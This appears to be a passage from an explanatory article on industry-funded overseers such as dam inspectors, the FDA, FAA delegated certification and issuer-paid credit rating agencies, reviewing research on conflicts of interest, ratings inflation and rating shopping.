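# Oversight bodies funded or staffed by the industry they oversee

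## How industries come to pay for or staff their own oversight

Overseers are public or private bodies that rate, inspect, audit, certify or discipline companies on behalf of others. Many get their money or staff from the companies they oversee. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Drug makers pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and aircraft manufacturers employ engineers who approve parts of a design on the government's behalf. Critics worry that overseers will go easy on the companies that pay them or employ their staff. Defenders reply that governments often will not fund the work and that outsiders often do not know enough to do it.

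In January 2019 a mining-waste dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the firms that inspected the dam. Brazilian prosecutors, relying on unnamed witnesses, said the inspection firm Tractebel refused to certify the dam as safe. They said Vale then dropped Tractebel, citing "divergences in the criteria", and turned to the German firm TÜV SÜD, which signed (Insurance Journal, 2019). TÜV SÜD has replied that its declaration described the dam's condition when the declaration went to Vale. Vale later paid $55.9 million to settle a US suit over what it had told investors about the dam's safety, without admitting or denying wrongdoing (*Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2023). *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reported in December that the engineers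 who certified the dam are due to testify in Munich.

### Why firms end up paying

Industries commonly help fund their regulators. In 2021 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed economic regulators, the public bodies that oversee sectors such as energy, water and transport. Of the 57 that described their funding, half relied entirely on fees, 28% entirely on the national budget and 22% on a mixture, according to the OECD's *Financial resources*.

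One cause is a shortage of public money. By the late 1980s, drug applications to the FDA were growing in number and complexity faster than Congress's funding for reviewing them. Reviews were slow, and their length varied so much between the agency's divisions that companies could not plan around them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge user fees, which are set by law and paid by regulated firms to fund a public agency's work. In return, the FDA committed to targets for how quickly it would decide on applications. American Action Forum's *Primer*, a guide to the law from a Washington policy institute, describes the purpose as a predictable income over several years, which the agency could use to hire and train reviewers.

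A regulator's independence also depends on how predictable its funding is. Nine in ten of the regulators that the OECD surveyed have their budgets decided every year, and the OECD regards the budget decision as a moment when outsiders can easily pressure a regulator. Publicly funded regulators reported fearing that the government would redirect their money, while fee-funded regulators worried about a downturn in the industry. Fees may therefore make an overseer less dependent on politicians but more dependent on the industry, and it is hard to say in general which is worse.

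Another argument for industry funding is fairness. Drug companies create the work of reviewing drug applications, so it seems reasonable that they, and through them the people who buy the drugs, should bear the cost instead of taxpayers at large. About four in five of the fee-funded regulators in the survey set their fees to recover costs. However, the firm that pays the regulator may not bear the cost itself. Until the end of 2021, Belgian households and businesses paid a surcharge on electricity and gas, which suppliers and network companies passed on to the energy regulator.

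Firms supply staff as well as money because they have the expertise. The engineers who best understand a new aircraft are usually the ones who designed it, and a government would have to hire a second group nearly as large and as skilled to repeat all their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead authorizes companies to issue certificates and carry out certain inspections for it, under a program that the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* supervises. This practice, in which a manufacturer's own staff or a private body approves a product on a regulator's behalf, is called delegated certification.

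### Five questions

Knowing only that industry funds an overseer reveals little about its incentives. Vale's inspectors and the FDA both took money from the firms they judged, but Vale could replace its inspector, which a drug company cannot do with the FDA. Five questions help identify such differences.

1. Who pays? The payer may be the firm under examination, its customers, its whole industry or the taxpayer.
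2. Who chooses the overseer? A firm may shop among several, or the law may assign it to one.
3. Who sets the amount? Among fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 43% set the fee themselves and 45% propose it to a parliament or a government body. A private inspector usually negotiates its price with the client.
4. Who can withdraw the money? The legal answer and the practical one can differ. Albania's water regulator has a right to its fees, but the courts are slow, so it meets utilities that have not paid and negotiates contracts for payment.
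5. Who does the checking? An overseer with secure funding may still depend on the firm's employees for the tests and measurements on which it bases its verdict.

The table applies these questions to five American arrangements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) makes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that is funded by its member firms and works under government supervision. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises both.

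| Overseer | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Who sets the amount | Who can withdraw the money | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Usually the seller of the bond | The seller of the bond | Agency and seller, by contract | The seller, by taking its next bond elsewhere | The agency's analysts, partly from the seller's information |
| FDA (drug review) | Drug companies and taxpayers | Congress, by law | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | Congress, by letting the fee law lapse | FDA reviewers, largely from the company's own trial data |
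| FINRA | Member brokerage firms | Congress requires membership, and there is no rival association | FINRA, under SEC supervision | No single firm, unless it leaves the business | FINRA staff |
| PCAOB | Mainly listed companies, with a share from brokerage firms | Congress, by law | The board, subject to SEC approval | The SEC or Congress; no single company | PCAOB inspectors |
| Aircraft certification | The manufacturer pays the staff who do delegated work; public money funds the FAA | The FAA authorizes the company, which selects the staff | The manufacturer, for its own staff | The manufacturer, for its own staff | The manufacturer's staff, under FAA oversight |

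Rating agencies differ from the other bodies because the seller of the bond is involved in nearly every decision about their funding. This arrangement is called issuer-pays. It is a form of auditee-pays, in which a firm under examination pays its examiner. Vale's inspections were also fully auditee-pays, since Vale picked the inspector, agreed the price and could end the contract.

FINRA takes no government money either, but brokerage firms have to join it. Congress requires firms that trade securities to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review*, a note by the law firm Sidley on a 2024 court ruling. The PCAOB gets most of its money from the auditors' clients and little from the audit firms it oversees. Its board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still clear, according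 to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

Companies influence the FDA's funding as a group. No single company can cut the agency off after an unwelcome decision, but every five years companies negotiate collectively with it over what their fees will fund. The FDA's current authority to collect the fees ends on October 1, 2027 unless Congress renews it. The agency may collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set floor, which American Action Forum describes as a guard against fees displacing public money.

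In aircraft certification, who employs the people assessing the aircraft matters more than who funds the FAA. Even if taxes funded the whole agency, its approvals could still depend on the judgement of people whom the manufacturer pays and promotes.

### A compulsory levy and a fee to a chosen overseer

Suppose an inspector finds a dam that it ought to fail. If the owner hired the inspector and can hire another next year, failing the dam puts future income at risk. Call the value of that income F. Passing the dam carries a different risk: with some probability p the dam will later give way and people will trace the error to the inspector, who then loses L in damages, lost clients and perhaps prosecution. An inspector who cares only about money will pass the dam when

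F > p × L.

If being strict would cost an inspector $1 million in future fees and being lenient could cost them $50 million, leniency makes financial sense whenever they put the chance of that loss below 2%. Most inspectors presumably also have a professional conscience that discourages leniency. But the calculation suggests that letting companies choose and pay their inspectors is most dangerous where failures are rare, take years to appear, or are hard to blame on anyone.

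Under a compulsory levy, a firm owes the same amount whatever the verdict and cannot switch to a rival overseer. The overseer therefore has almost no fee income at stake in any single decision, so even a small chance of being caught gives it reason to be honest. This can also hold when the levy is not a flat charge. A drug company pays the FDA a fee for each application that requires clinical data, but it cannot take the application to a competing agency.

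The usual defence of the chosen fee is that an overseer must protect its reputation. Clients will pay for a certificate only if investors, insurers or the public believe it, so an overseer that passes everyone will eventually be unable to sell its certificates. This makes L large in the inequality. The defence is stronger when outsiders can quickly tell a careless certificate from a careful one, and when no single client supplies much of the overseer's revenue. The SEC does not rely on reputation alone. One of its rules forbids a rating agency to rate a client that supplies 10% or more of the agency's annual net revenue. In March 2026 the SEC refused the rating firm Egan-Jones a temporary exemption from this rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

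An overseer funded by a levy still faces pressure from the industry. If its income rises and falls with the industry's revenue, it has some reason to want the industry to grow. Firms can also lobby together over the level of the levy or the terms of its renewal. These pressures are likely to make the overseer lenient toward the whole sector, whereas a fee paid to an overseer the firm chooses encourages leniency toward particular clients. Detecting the two kinds of leniency requires different evidence. Comparing how an overseer treats different firms could reveal favours to a large client but would miss a standard that is too low for everyone.

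### Capture

Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees at the expense of the people it exists to protect. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the shift must be consistent or repeated and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Their definition therefore excludes an agency that favours industry through drift or error, and one whose sound rules happen to help the firms. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or entirely replacing the arrangement.

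### How bias shows up in data

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward industry's, and show that industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. Few allegations meet all three requirements. For example, later writers treated a much-quoted 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only a prediction, from a man with an interest in the matter.

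The public interest is hard to define. In ProMarket, Daniel Carpenter proposes using the aims that Congress has written into statutes as one benchmark, and concedes that there are no agreed warning signs of capture.

Bias in an overseer's judgements is a narrower question and easier to study, because researchers don't have to prove anyone's intent. They do need a comparison. A 98% pass rate for dams is uninformative by itself, because 98% of dams may be sound. Researchers need to know how an overseer paid by someone else would have judged the same dams. Sometimes two overseers examine the same firm, and their judgements can be compared. Sometimes a change in the law alters who pays for the oversight of one group of firms but not of a similar group, and researchers can use the second group to estimate what would have happened without the change.

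Disagreement between two overseers does not show which of them is right. Tractebel and TÜV SÜD could have differed honestly over method, as Vale implied when it dropped Tractebel. Researchers therefore look for later outcomes that the overseer does not control, such as a loan default, a drug recall or an aircraft crash. If bonds with the same grade from two agencies default at very different rates, at least one agency's grades are misleading. These outcomes take time to appear, and some are so rare that decades of data include only a handful. One dam collapse is a reason to investigate the inspector, but it cannot establish how client payment affects inspectors in general.

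Money can also change how well an overseer works. A regulator that begins to collect fees and then approves more products sooner may have lowered its standard, or it may have hired enough reviewers to clear a backlog and recognize good products faster. Checking both how many bad products it approves and how many good ones it refuses helps to tell these apart. A lower standard increases the first error and reduces the second, while better-informed review reduces both. Wrongly refused products are hard to count because nobody sees how they would have performed, so researchers rely heavily on the approvals that went wrong.

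Counts of safety warnings are also a flawed measure of approval standards. User fees pay for monitoring drugs after approval as well, as American Action Forum notes, and an agency that looks harder for side effects will find more of them. Safety warnings could therefore rise even if the standard for approval stayed the same.

The hardest problem is that firms that choose lenient overseers may differ from other firms to begin with. A company with a doubtful dam gains far more from a lenient inspector than a company whose dam is sound enough to pass any inspection. The company with the sound dam may prefer a strict inspector, whose certificate impresses its insurers. Weak firms therefore tend to choose lenient inspectors, and they would fail more often than other firms under any inspector.

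Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of dams with client-chosen inspectors later fail, compared with 2% of dams with government-assigned inspectors. If 5% of the first group would have failed even with assigned inspectors, three points of the four-point gap come from the dams themselves and only one from the way their owners chose and paid the inspector. Differences in failure rates can be misleading even when every inspector applies the same standard. If all inspectors pass any dam with less than a 5% risk of failure, an inspector whose clients own old dams with a 4% risk can expect four times the failure rate among approved dams as one whose clients own new dams with a 1% risk.

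Adjusting for age, size and other recorded features removes some of this bias, but owners often know things about their dams that no data set contains. Assigning inspectors by lottery deals with the problem, because each kind of inspector then gets about the same mix of sound and doubtful dams. Governments seldom hold such lotteries, so most researchers have to rely on a rule change that firms did not choose, and then argue that nothing else altered the firms' prospects at the same time.

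## Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a letter grade. The Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B down to D, for a borrower in default. Plus and minus signs split most letters into three steps, or notches. Bonds rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and those below are speculative, or "junk". Moody's uses different symbols for equivalent steps. White (2010), in *The Credit Rating Agencies*, put the market shares of Moody's, S&P and Fitch at about 40%, 40% and 15%.

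A company that plans to sell a bond (the issuer) usually pays one or more rating agencies to rate the bond. Analysts study the issuer's accounts and other information it provides, without auditing them, and decide on a grade. The agency publishes the grade and raises or lowers it as the issuer's prospects change. SEC rules from 2008 and 2009 bar analysts from negotiating fees and bar agencies from rating complex securities they helped design, but the agency as a whole still depends on the issuer's fee.

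### Why issuers need a rating

Investors may accept a lower interest rate on a bond with a high grade, which is reason enough for many issuers to pay for a rating. American bank regulators gave issuers another reason in 1936, when they prohibited banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators then tied insurers' minimum capital to the ratings of their bonds, and federal pension regulators took a similar approach in the 1970s. An issuer without a good grade from an accepted agency could therefore lose many of its largest potential buyers, whatever those buyers thought of the bond.

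The SEC wanted to tie the capital of brokerage firms to ratings as well, but it worried that a sham agency might sell AAA grades to anyone who paid. In 1975 it created a category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and accepted ratings only from agencies in the category. Other financial regulators adopted the same list. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted four more agencies without publishing its criteria, but mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000. Congress wrote criteria into law in 2006. By early 2010 there were ten recognized agencies, though White judged that the newcomers had done little to change the position of the big three.

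These rules make it hard to tell how much information ratings contain. Bond prices move when a major agency changes a grade, but investors may be reacting to the bond's new legal status rather than to news about the borrower. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) avoids this problem by studying 1909, when John Moody published the first bond ratings and no regulation relied on them. Yields on the rated bonds moved in response, so investors found the ratings informative, at least at the time.

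### From subscribers to issuers

Moody sold investors manuals of his railroad bond ratings, and for about six decades the agencies made their money from such sales. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. White lists four explanations for the change and says nobody has established which is right.

The best-known explanation for why rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors is the spread of the photocopier. One subscriber could now copy the manual for friends, and the agencies may have feared losing sales. Another explanation is that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened bond investors, which made sound companies more willing to pay someone to vouch for them. White notes that the same fright should have made investors more willing to pay too. The bankruptcy therefore does little to explain why agencies switched from charging investors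 to charging issuers.

The agencies may also have realized belatedly that regulation had made their approval essential to issuers. The 1975 category came too late to cause either switch, but the older rules for banks and insurers could have contributed. Those rules don't explain, however, why the agencies waited more than thirty years to take advantage. Finally, White suggests that the industry could have ended up charging either the buyers or the sellers of bonds, much as newspapers can charge readers, advertisers or both.

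### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's switched to charging issuers four years before S&P did, so researchers can compare an agency that charged issuers with one that did not. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

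If companies had simply become safer during the 1970s, Moody's grades for the same bonds should have risen as well, and the gap should have remained.

S&P's grades rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer of a typical bond $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Grades rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P larger fees, or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods in 1974 would not obviously produce that pattern, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the conflict of interest caused the rise.

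*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) looked at the same switches and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. A company may tell an agency it hires things that it would not tell the public. On this view, S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it knew too little. Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic than investor-paid ones, the companies went on to earn higher profits. After the switch, the issuer-paid agencies' ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

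The rise in S&P's grades is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Weak borrowers may have gained most because they had the greatest incentive to press for a better grade, or because outsiders knew least about them. The link with larger fees is harder to explain by better information, although large issuers may have had more to disclose. Bias and better information could also both have raised grades, since an agency can learn more about its clients and still resolve its doubts in their favour. A study that follows ratings through to defaults and includes data on what each client paid is more likely to separate the two effects.

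### Consulting fees in India

Rating agencies also sell issuers other services, such as advice on managing risk. For a fee, an agency will tell a company how a planned merger or share repurchase would affect its rating. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive said that the firm had considered offering this service and had seen the potential conflicts, since an agency that has promised a AAA rating will find it awkward to give a lower one later. Fitch launched such a service in 2002.

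In 2010 India's securities regulator ordered credit rating agencies to disclose which issuers bought non-rating services from them and what share of each issuer's payments went to those services. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched the disclosures to the ratings of 7,083 firms between 2010 and 2015. The agencies included local affiliates of S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Only 473 of the firms bought non-rating services in that period.

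After allowing for industry, firms that bought services from rating agencies had ratings about three notches higher than other firms. Most of that gap arose because buyers tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted, and so deserved better grades. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the grades that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year, when the firm was buying services from some of them and not from others. They also allowed for some agencies being stricter than others in a given year. The gap shrank to 0.3 notches, and it was larger when the firm paid more.

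The favour was larger where a higher rating could open up more buyers. Indian rules use ratings to restrict what insurers and mutual funds may buy, with important cut-offs at AA- and BBB-. When agencies disagreed about a firm that one of them had placed just below a cut-off, the agency with the consulting contract rated it about one notch higher. Baghai and Becker advise caution with this figure because they selected these firms partly by their ratings, which are also the outcome they were studying.

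Firms that bought services from the agency rating them had a default rate over the following year about one percentage point higher than that of other firms with the same rating, in a sample where the average was 3.8%. Among junk-rated firms the difference was about 12 points, but that estimate is based on fewer than 50 observations of firms that bought services. An agency that works closely with a firm might have good reasons to rate it higher, because it might discover strengths that its rivals had missed or its advice might make the firm safer. In either case, though, the firm should default no more often than others with the same rating.

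The default result supports the charge of bias, though perhaps less strongly than it seems to. A firm either defaults or does not, whichever agency rated it, so this test has to compare different firms instead of two ratings of the same firm. The gap in default rates also looks too large to result from grades inflated by 0.3 notches. In the Indian data, about 2.3% of firms rated BBB and 5.4% of those rated BB defaulted within a year, a difference of roughly one percentage point per notch. Inflation of 0.3 notches should therefore add only about 0.3 points to the default rate near that boundary. Either the agencies inflated grades by more than the comparison of grades shows, or buyers were riskier for reasons that had little to do with the agency they paid.

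Baghai and Becker cannot tell whether the agencies sold lenient ratings or whether clients used the consulting to learn how to exploit the agencies' models. The difference hardly matters to an investor holding the bond, but the two problems need different remedies. Separating consultants from rating analysts would do little to stop a client that has learned which numbers to improve. The Indian agencies already had such barriers during the study period.

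### Loans that cost more after a downgrade

Some corporate loan contracts list an interest rate for each credit rating the borrower might have, so a downgrade can immediately cost the borrower money. In 2005 Walt Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line on these terms. A fall from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, because both ratings carried the same rate. A further fall to A- would have added one basis point, or $225,000 a year if Disney had borrowed the full amount.

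An agency that cares only about credit risk should ignore how much a downgrade would raise the interest rate on a borrower's loan. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2020, revised 2025) tested whether S&P and Moody's do ignore this, using 1,988 loans made to 510 American borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, an agency downgraded 2.6% of the borrowers. When the next downgrade would raise the borrower's interest rate by about 12 basis points more than usual (one standard deviation), the quarterly downgrade rate was about 1.9%, or 26% lower.

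Companies that expect to do well might choose loans with steep penalties because they do not expect to pay them. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared the same loan at different times, as its borrower moved between cheap and expensive steps in the table, and found a larger effect. The borrower's initial choice among agencies cannot easily explain the downgrades either, because they came after the loan was signed.

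Agencies were most reluctant to downgrade a client when they had the most influence over its costs. When two agencies disagree, Herpfer and Maturana assume that the better rating sets the interest rate, so a downgrade by the harsher agency costs the borrower nothing. Agencies hesitated more when theirs was the only rating or the better one, and when the client was likely to bring them more revenue. When a loan's interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings, the steepness of its penalties was unrelated to downgrades.

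During the collapse in commodity prices that began in 2014, anyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies still mainly downgraded the companies that a downgrade would cost little. This is persuasive evidence that borrowers with more to lose don't avoid downgrades simply by hiding bad news better, but it is limited, because the agencies downgraded companies in these industries only 16 times during the slump.

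The evidence that agencies delay costly downgrades is considerably better than the evidence on how misleading the delay makes their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana used share prices and debts to estimate how close each company was to default. Among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default when the analysis compared companies within an industry and year, but not reliably so in the basic version.

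Lenders appear to know about the problem. Banks charged borrowers a margin over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6% higher when the loan's penalties were one standard deviation steeper, even though steeper penalties ought to protect the bank. Investors who later bought such loans from the banks seemed to demand less compensation, although this finding is based on resale prices for only 75 loans.

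S&P paid $1.375 billion in February 2015 to settle with the US Department of Justice over its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's paid $864 million in January 2017. Both acknowledged departing from their own standards and renewed their commitments to the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no change in how the agencies treated corporate borrowers after S&P's settlement. Downgrades remained less likely when they were costly. The agencies' behaviour had not detectably changed after the financial crisis either, when the threat of lawsuits might have made them more careful.

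However, the data end in December 2016, so they cover seven quarters after S&P's settlement and none after Moody's. Downgrades are also rare enough that the study could easily miss a modest improvement. Nor does it test whether the agencies became stricter with mortgage securities, the subject of the settlements. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a large penalty for one kind of rating quickly changes how agencies treat clients in another.

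### The reputation defence

Rating agencies rely on the reputation argument described earlier, and say that no single fee is worth losing investors' trust.

White thinks that this concern kept the conflict in check for about three decades after the switch. Thousands of companies and governments issued bonds, so no agency depended heavily on any one of them. Their finances were also fairly transparent, so outsiders would soon have noticed an absurd grade. In terms of the earlier inequality, F > p × L, the fee (F) was small and the chance of exposure (p) was high. The usual complaint in those years was that the agencies were too harsh. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, claiming that the agency had deliberately underrated the district's bonds because it had not asked Moody's for a rating. A court dismissed the case.

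In the 2000s, a small number of investment banks brought the rating agencies most of their business in mortgage securities, and any of them could threaten to take much of it elsewhere. The securities were complicated and had little history, so errors took longer to spot. Of the collateralized debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) that S&P had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007, 80% had fallen to junk by mid-2009. The collapse in house prices would have made an honest forecaster's ratings wrong too, so this figure does not measure bias. But it does show how long an agency could go on selling bad ratings before its reputation suffered.

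The defence has some support for ordinary corporate bonds. The strongest evidence is Bonsall's finding that ratings became more accurate once issuers paid for them. Baghai and Becker also cite a 2012 study by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no statistically detectable relation between the size of the fee and the rating among American bonds whose prospectuses disclosed the fee. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

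The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends issuer payment, points out that securities with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage securities of the crisis. This comparison tests whether the agencies ranked borrowers in the right order, but not whether the ratings were too generous overall. If an agency raised every rating by two notches, the order would stay the same, but an insurer relying on those ratings would hold too little capital.

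Other research on corporate issuers finds that concern for their reputation did not stop agencies from favouring some clients. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less. The advantage was larger for firms with more incentive to press the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. A comparison across types of debt, described in a summary published by the Review of Finance, found that agencies gave the most generous ratings to whichever type earned them the most at the time. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes mortgage securities, as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds.

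The evidence fits a modest bias in corporate ratings better than no bias. A shift of 0.3 notches, or a downgrade that comes some months late, can pass as an honest difference of opinion. Rating agencies' concern for their reputation does little to prevent such errors, because nobody can identify them individually. It probably does prevent cruder favours, such as a AAA rating for a company that everyone knows is failing.

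Regulation weakens the defence further. Mählmann found that investors paid less for bonds issued by rating agencies' long-standing clients, so they evidently discounted the ratings to some extent. In an ordinary market, an agency whose ratings investors doubted would lose business. But insurers whose capital requirements depend on official ratings need those ratings even if they don't believe them, so issuers will keep paying for them.

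Slow downgrades are weak evidence of how the issuer's fee affects ratings. Critics often blame the fee for delays such as that over Enron, which the large agencies kept at investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in 2001. But White cites research that traces the same slowness back to the 1930s, when investors paid for ratings. Many investors also like stable ratings because a change in grade can force them to trade. Herpfer and Maturana's comparison is more informative because it tests whether agencies are slower when the delay saves a client money.

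### Ratings paid for by investors

Making investors pay again would remove the issuer's direct financial influence over the agency, but people could once more copy ratings without paying for them. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, use a theoretical model to show that investor payment is efficient if agencies can keep non-payers from using the ratings. If they cannot, the market produces too little information. Issuer-paid agencies avoid that problem by publishing their ratings to everyone.

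Egan-Jones, a small American agency, built its business on selling ratings to investors and won SEC recognition in 2007. Some of the research Baghai and Becker cite finds investor-paid ratings more precise than issuer-paid ones. But investors also have a stake in ratings. An investor who owns a bond gains if its price rises, while one who has sold it short (borrowed and sold it, hoping to buy it back for less) gains if it falls.

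In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for recognition. The agency had claimed not to know whether its subscribers held long or short positions in particular securities. According to the SEC, staff knew some clients' positions, and the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst, at least three times. Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested the effect of such knowledge in an experiment, described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They gave business students the output of a rating model and told them whether an important client was betting for or against the company being rated. The students rated the company higher when the client owned its securities and lower when the client had sold them short. The effect was weaker when the students learned that the company's other investors were sophisticated.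 Because the students had no career or licence at risk, the experiment shows that the temptation exists but gives little indication of how strong it is in a real agency.

Capital rules give investors another reason to want high ratings. An insurer that buys a riskier bond earns more interest but must normally hold more capital against it. If the bond has a higher rating than its risk warrants, the insurer earns the interest without holding the extra capital. Fazeli, in *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, examined whether Egan-Jones, whose ratings American insurance regulators accept, catered to this preference. Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. Among bonds that Moody's had also rated, those with higher yields tended to have better ratings from Egan-Jones relative to Moody's. The difference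 was greater where the better rating could move the bond into a class with a lower capital requirement.

A high yield is only the market's estimate of risk, so Egan-Jones may sometimes have been right to disagree with it. But that explains less well why its generous ratings were concentrated around the capital thresholds. Fazeli concludes that rules based on ratings can inflate them regardless of who pays the agency. The same thresholds mattered in India, where issuers paid. Changing who pays without changing the rules may therefore still leave the agency with a client who wants a high rating.

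Insurance regulators are now dealing with a version of this problem in private credit, meaning loans and bonds that borrowers place directly with investors instead of selling on public markets. Nearly half of American life insurers' bonds are privately placed, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). In June, the Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported on research that found ratings in this market systematically too generous. In September, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the state regulators set common standards, was tightening its checks on the ratings and valuations behind $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026).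 Private bonds seldom trade, so outsiders often lack the market price they could compare with a public bond's rating, and an inflated rating may go unnoticed until the borrower stops paying.

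## Rating shopping and ratings inflation

Economists call ratings inflated when they are systematically higher than the risk of default warrants. The issuer's fee gives an agency an incentive to rate generously, but published ratings can be inflated even if no agency does so. One cause is rating shopping, in which an issuer seeks several opinions and publishes only the most favourable.

### Inflation without dishonesty

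Suppose several agencies assess the same bond on a numerical scale. Each agency is right on average, but its opinions contain errors. These errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of opinions fall within s of the truth. The issuer asks two agencies and publishes the higher opinion.

Call the two errors a and b. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them:

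max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

Over many bonds the errors average zero, so the first term adds nothing. The difference a − b is also normal, with standard deviation s√2, and its average size is 2s/√π. Half of that is s/√π, so the published opinion overstates the bond's quality by about 0.56s on average. With three agencies the figure is 3s/(2√π), or about 0.85s. If s is one notch, an issuer that consults three honest agencies can expect to gain most of a notch.

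Shopping is especially useful to an issuer whose bond falls just short of an important grade. The last column of the table gives the chance that a bond whose true quality is s below a cut-off gets at least one opinion above it.

| Opinions sought | Expected overstatement | Chance of clearing the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 58% |

Investors who know how many opinions the issuer sought, and how much agencies tend to disagree, can subtract the expected overstatement, but they still lose some information. After the correction, the more favorable of two opinions has a typical error 0.83 times that of a single opinion, compared with 0.71 times for the average of both.

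If an issuer shows one rating and conceals how many it requested, investors have to guess how much to correct for rating shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reports that before 2010, a seller of complex securities could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep a rating it disliked hidden. Some investors take ratings at face value. Regulators' capital rules don't correct for shopping either, so an insurer holds the same capital against an A-rated bond whether the issuer consulted one agency or five.

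Private rules can reward shopping too. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers' bond indexes used the lower of a bond's Moody's and S&P ratings to decide whether it was investment grade. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, regard this change as cementing investors' acceptance of Fitch. The middle of three ratings is never below the lower of any two, so adding a Fitch rating could move a bond from the junk index to the investment-grade index but not the reverse. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, its issuer therefore had good reason to seek a Fitch rating, even if Fitch was no more lenient than its rivals.

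### Complex assets

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so shopping alone does not explain why inflation became such a problem in the 2000s. In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that it was triggered by assets becoming more complex. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, the issuer chooses which forecasts to publish, and investors do not account for this selection.

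Agencies give a simple asset similar ratings, so an issuer gains little by hiding one. Publishing every rating may even raise the asset's price, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. Agencies disagree more about a complex asset, which corresponds to a larger s in the example above, and the gain from publishing only the best rating grows in proportion. Ratings inflation can therefore rise without any agency lowering its standards. Adding agencies increases inflation further because the issuer has more ratings to choose from.

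The model depends on investors failing to notice that issuers choose which ratings to publish. This is more plausible for a new kind of security with a short record than for ordinary corporate bonds, which investors have watched default for a century.

### Trusting investors and booms

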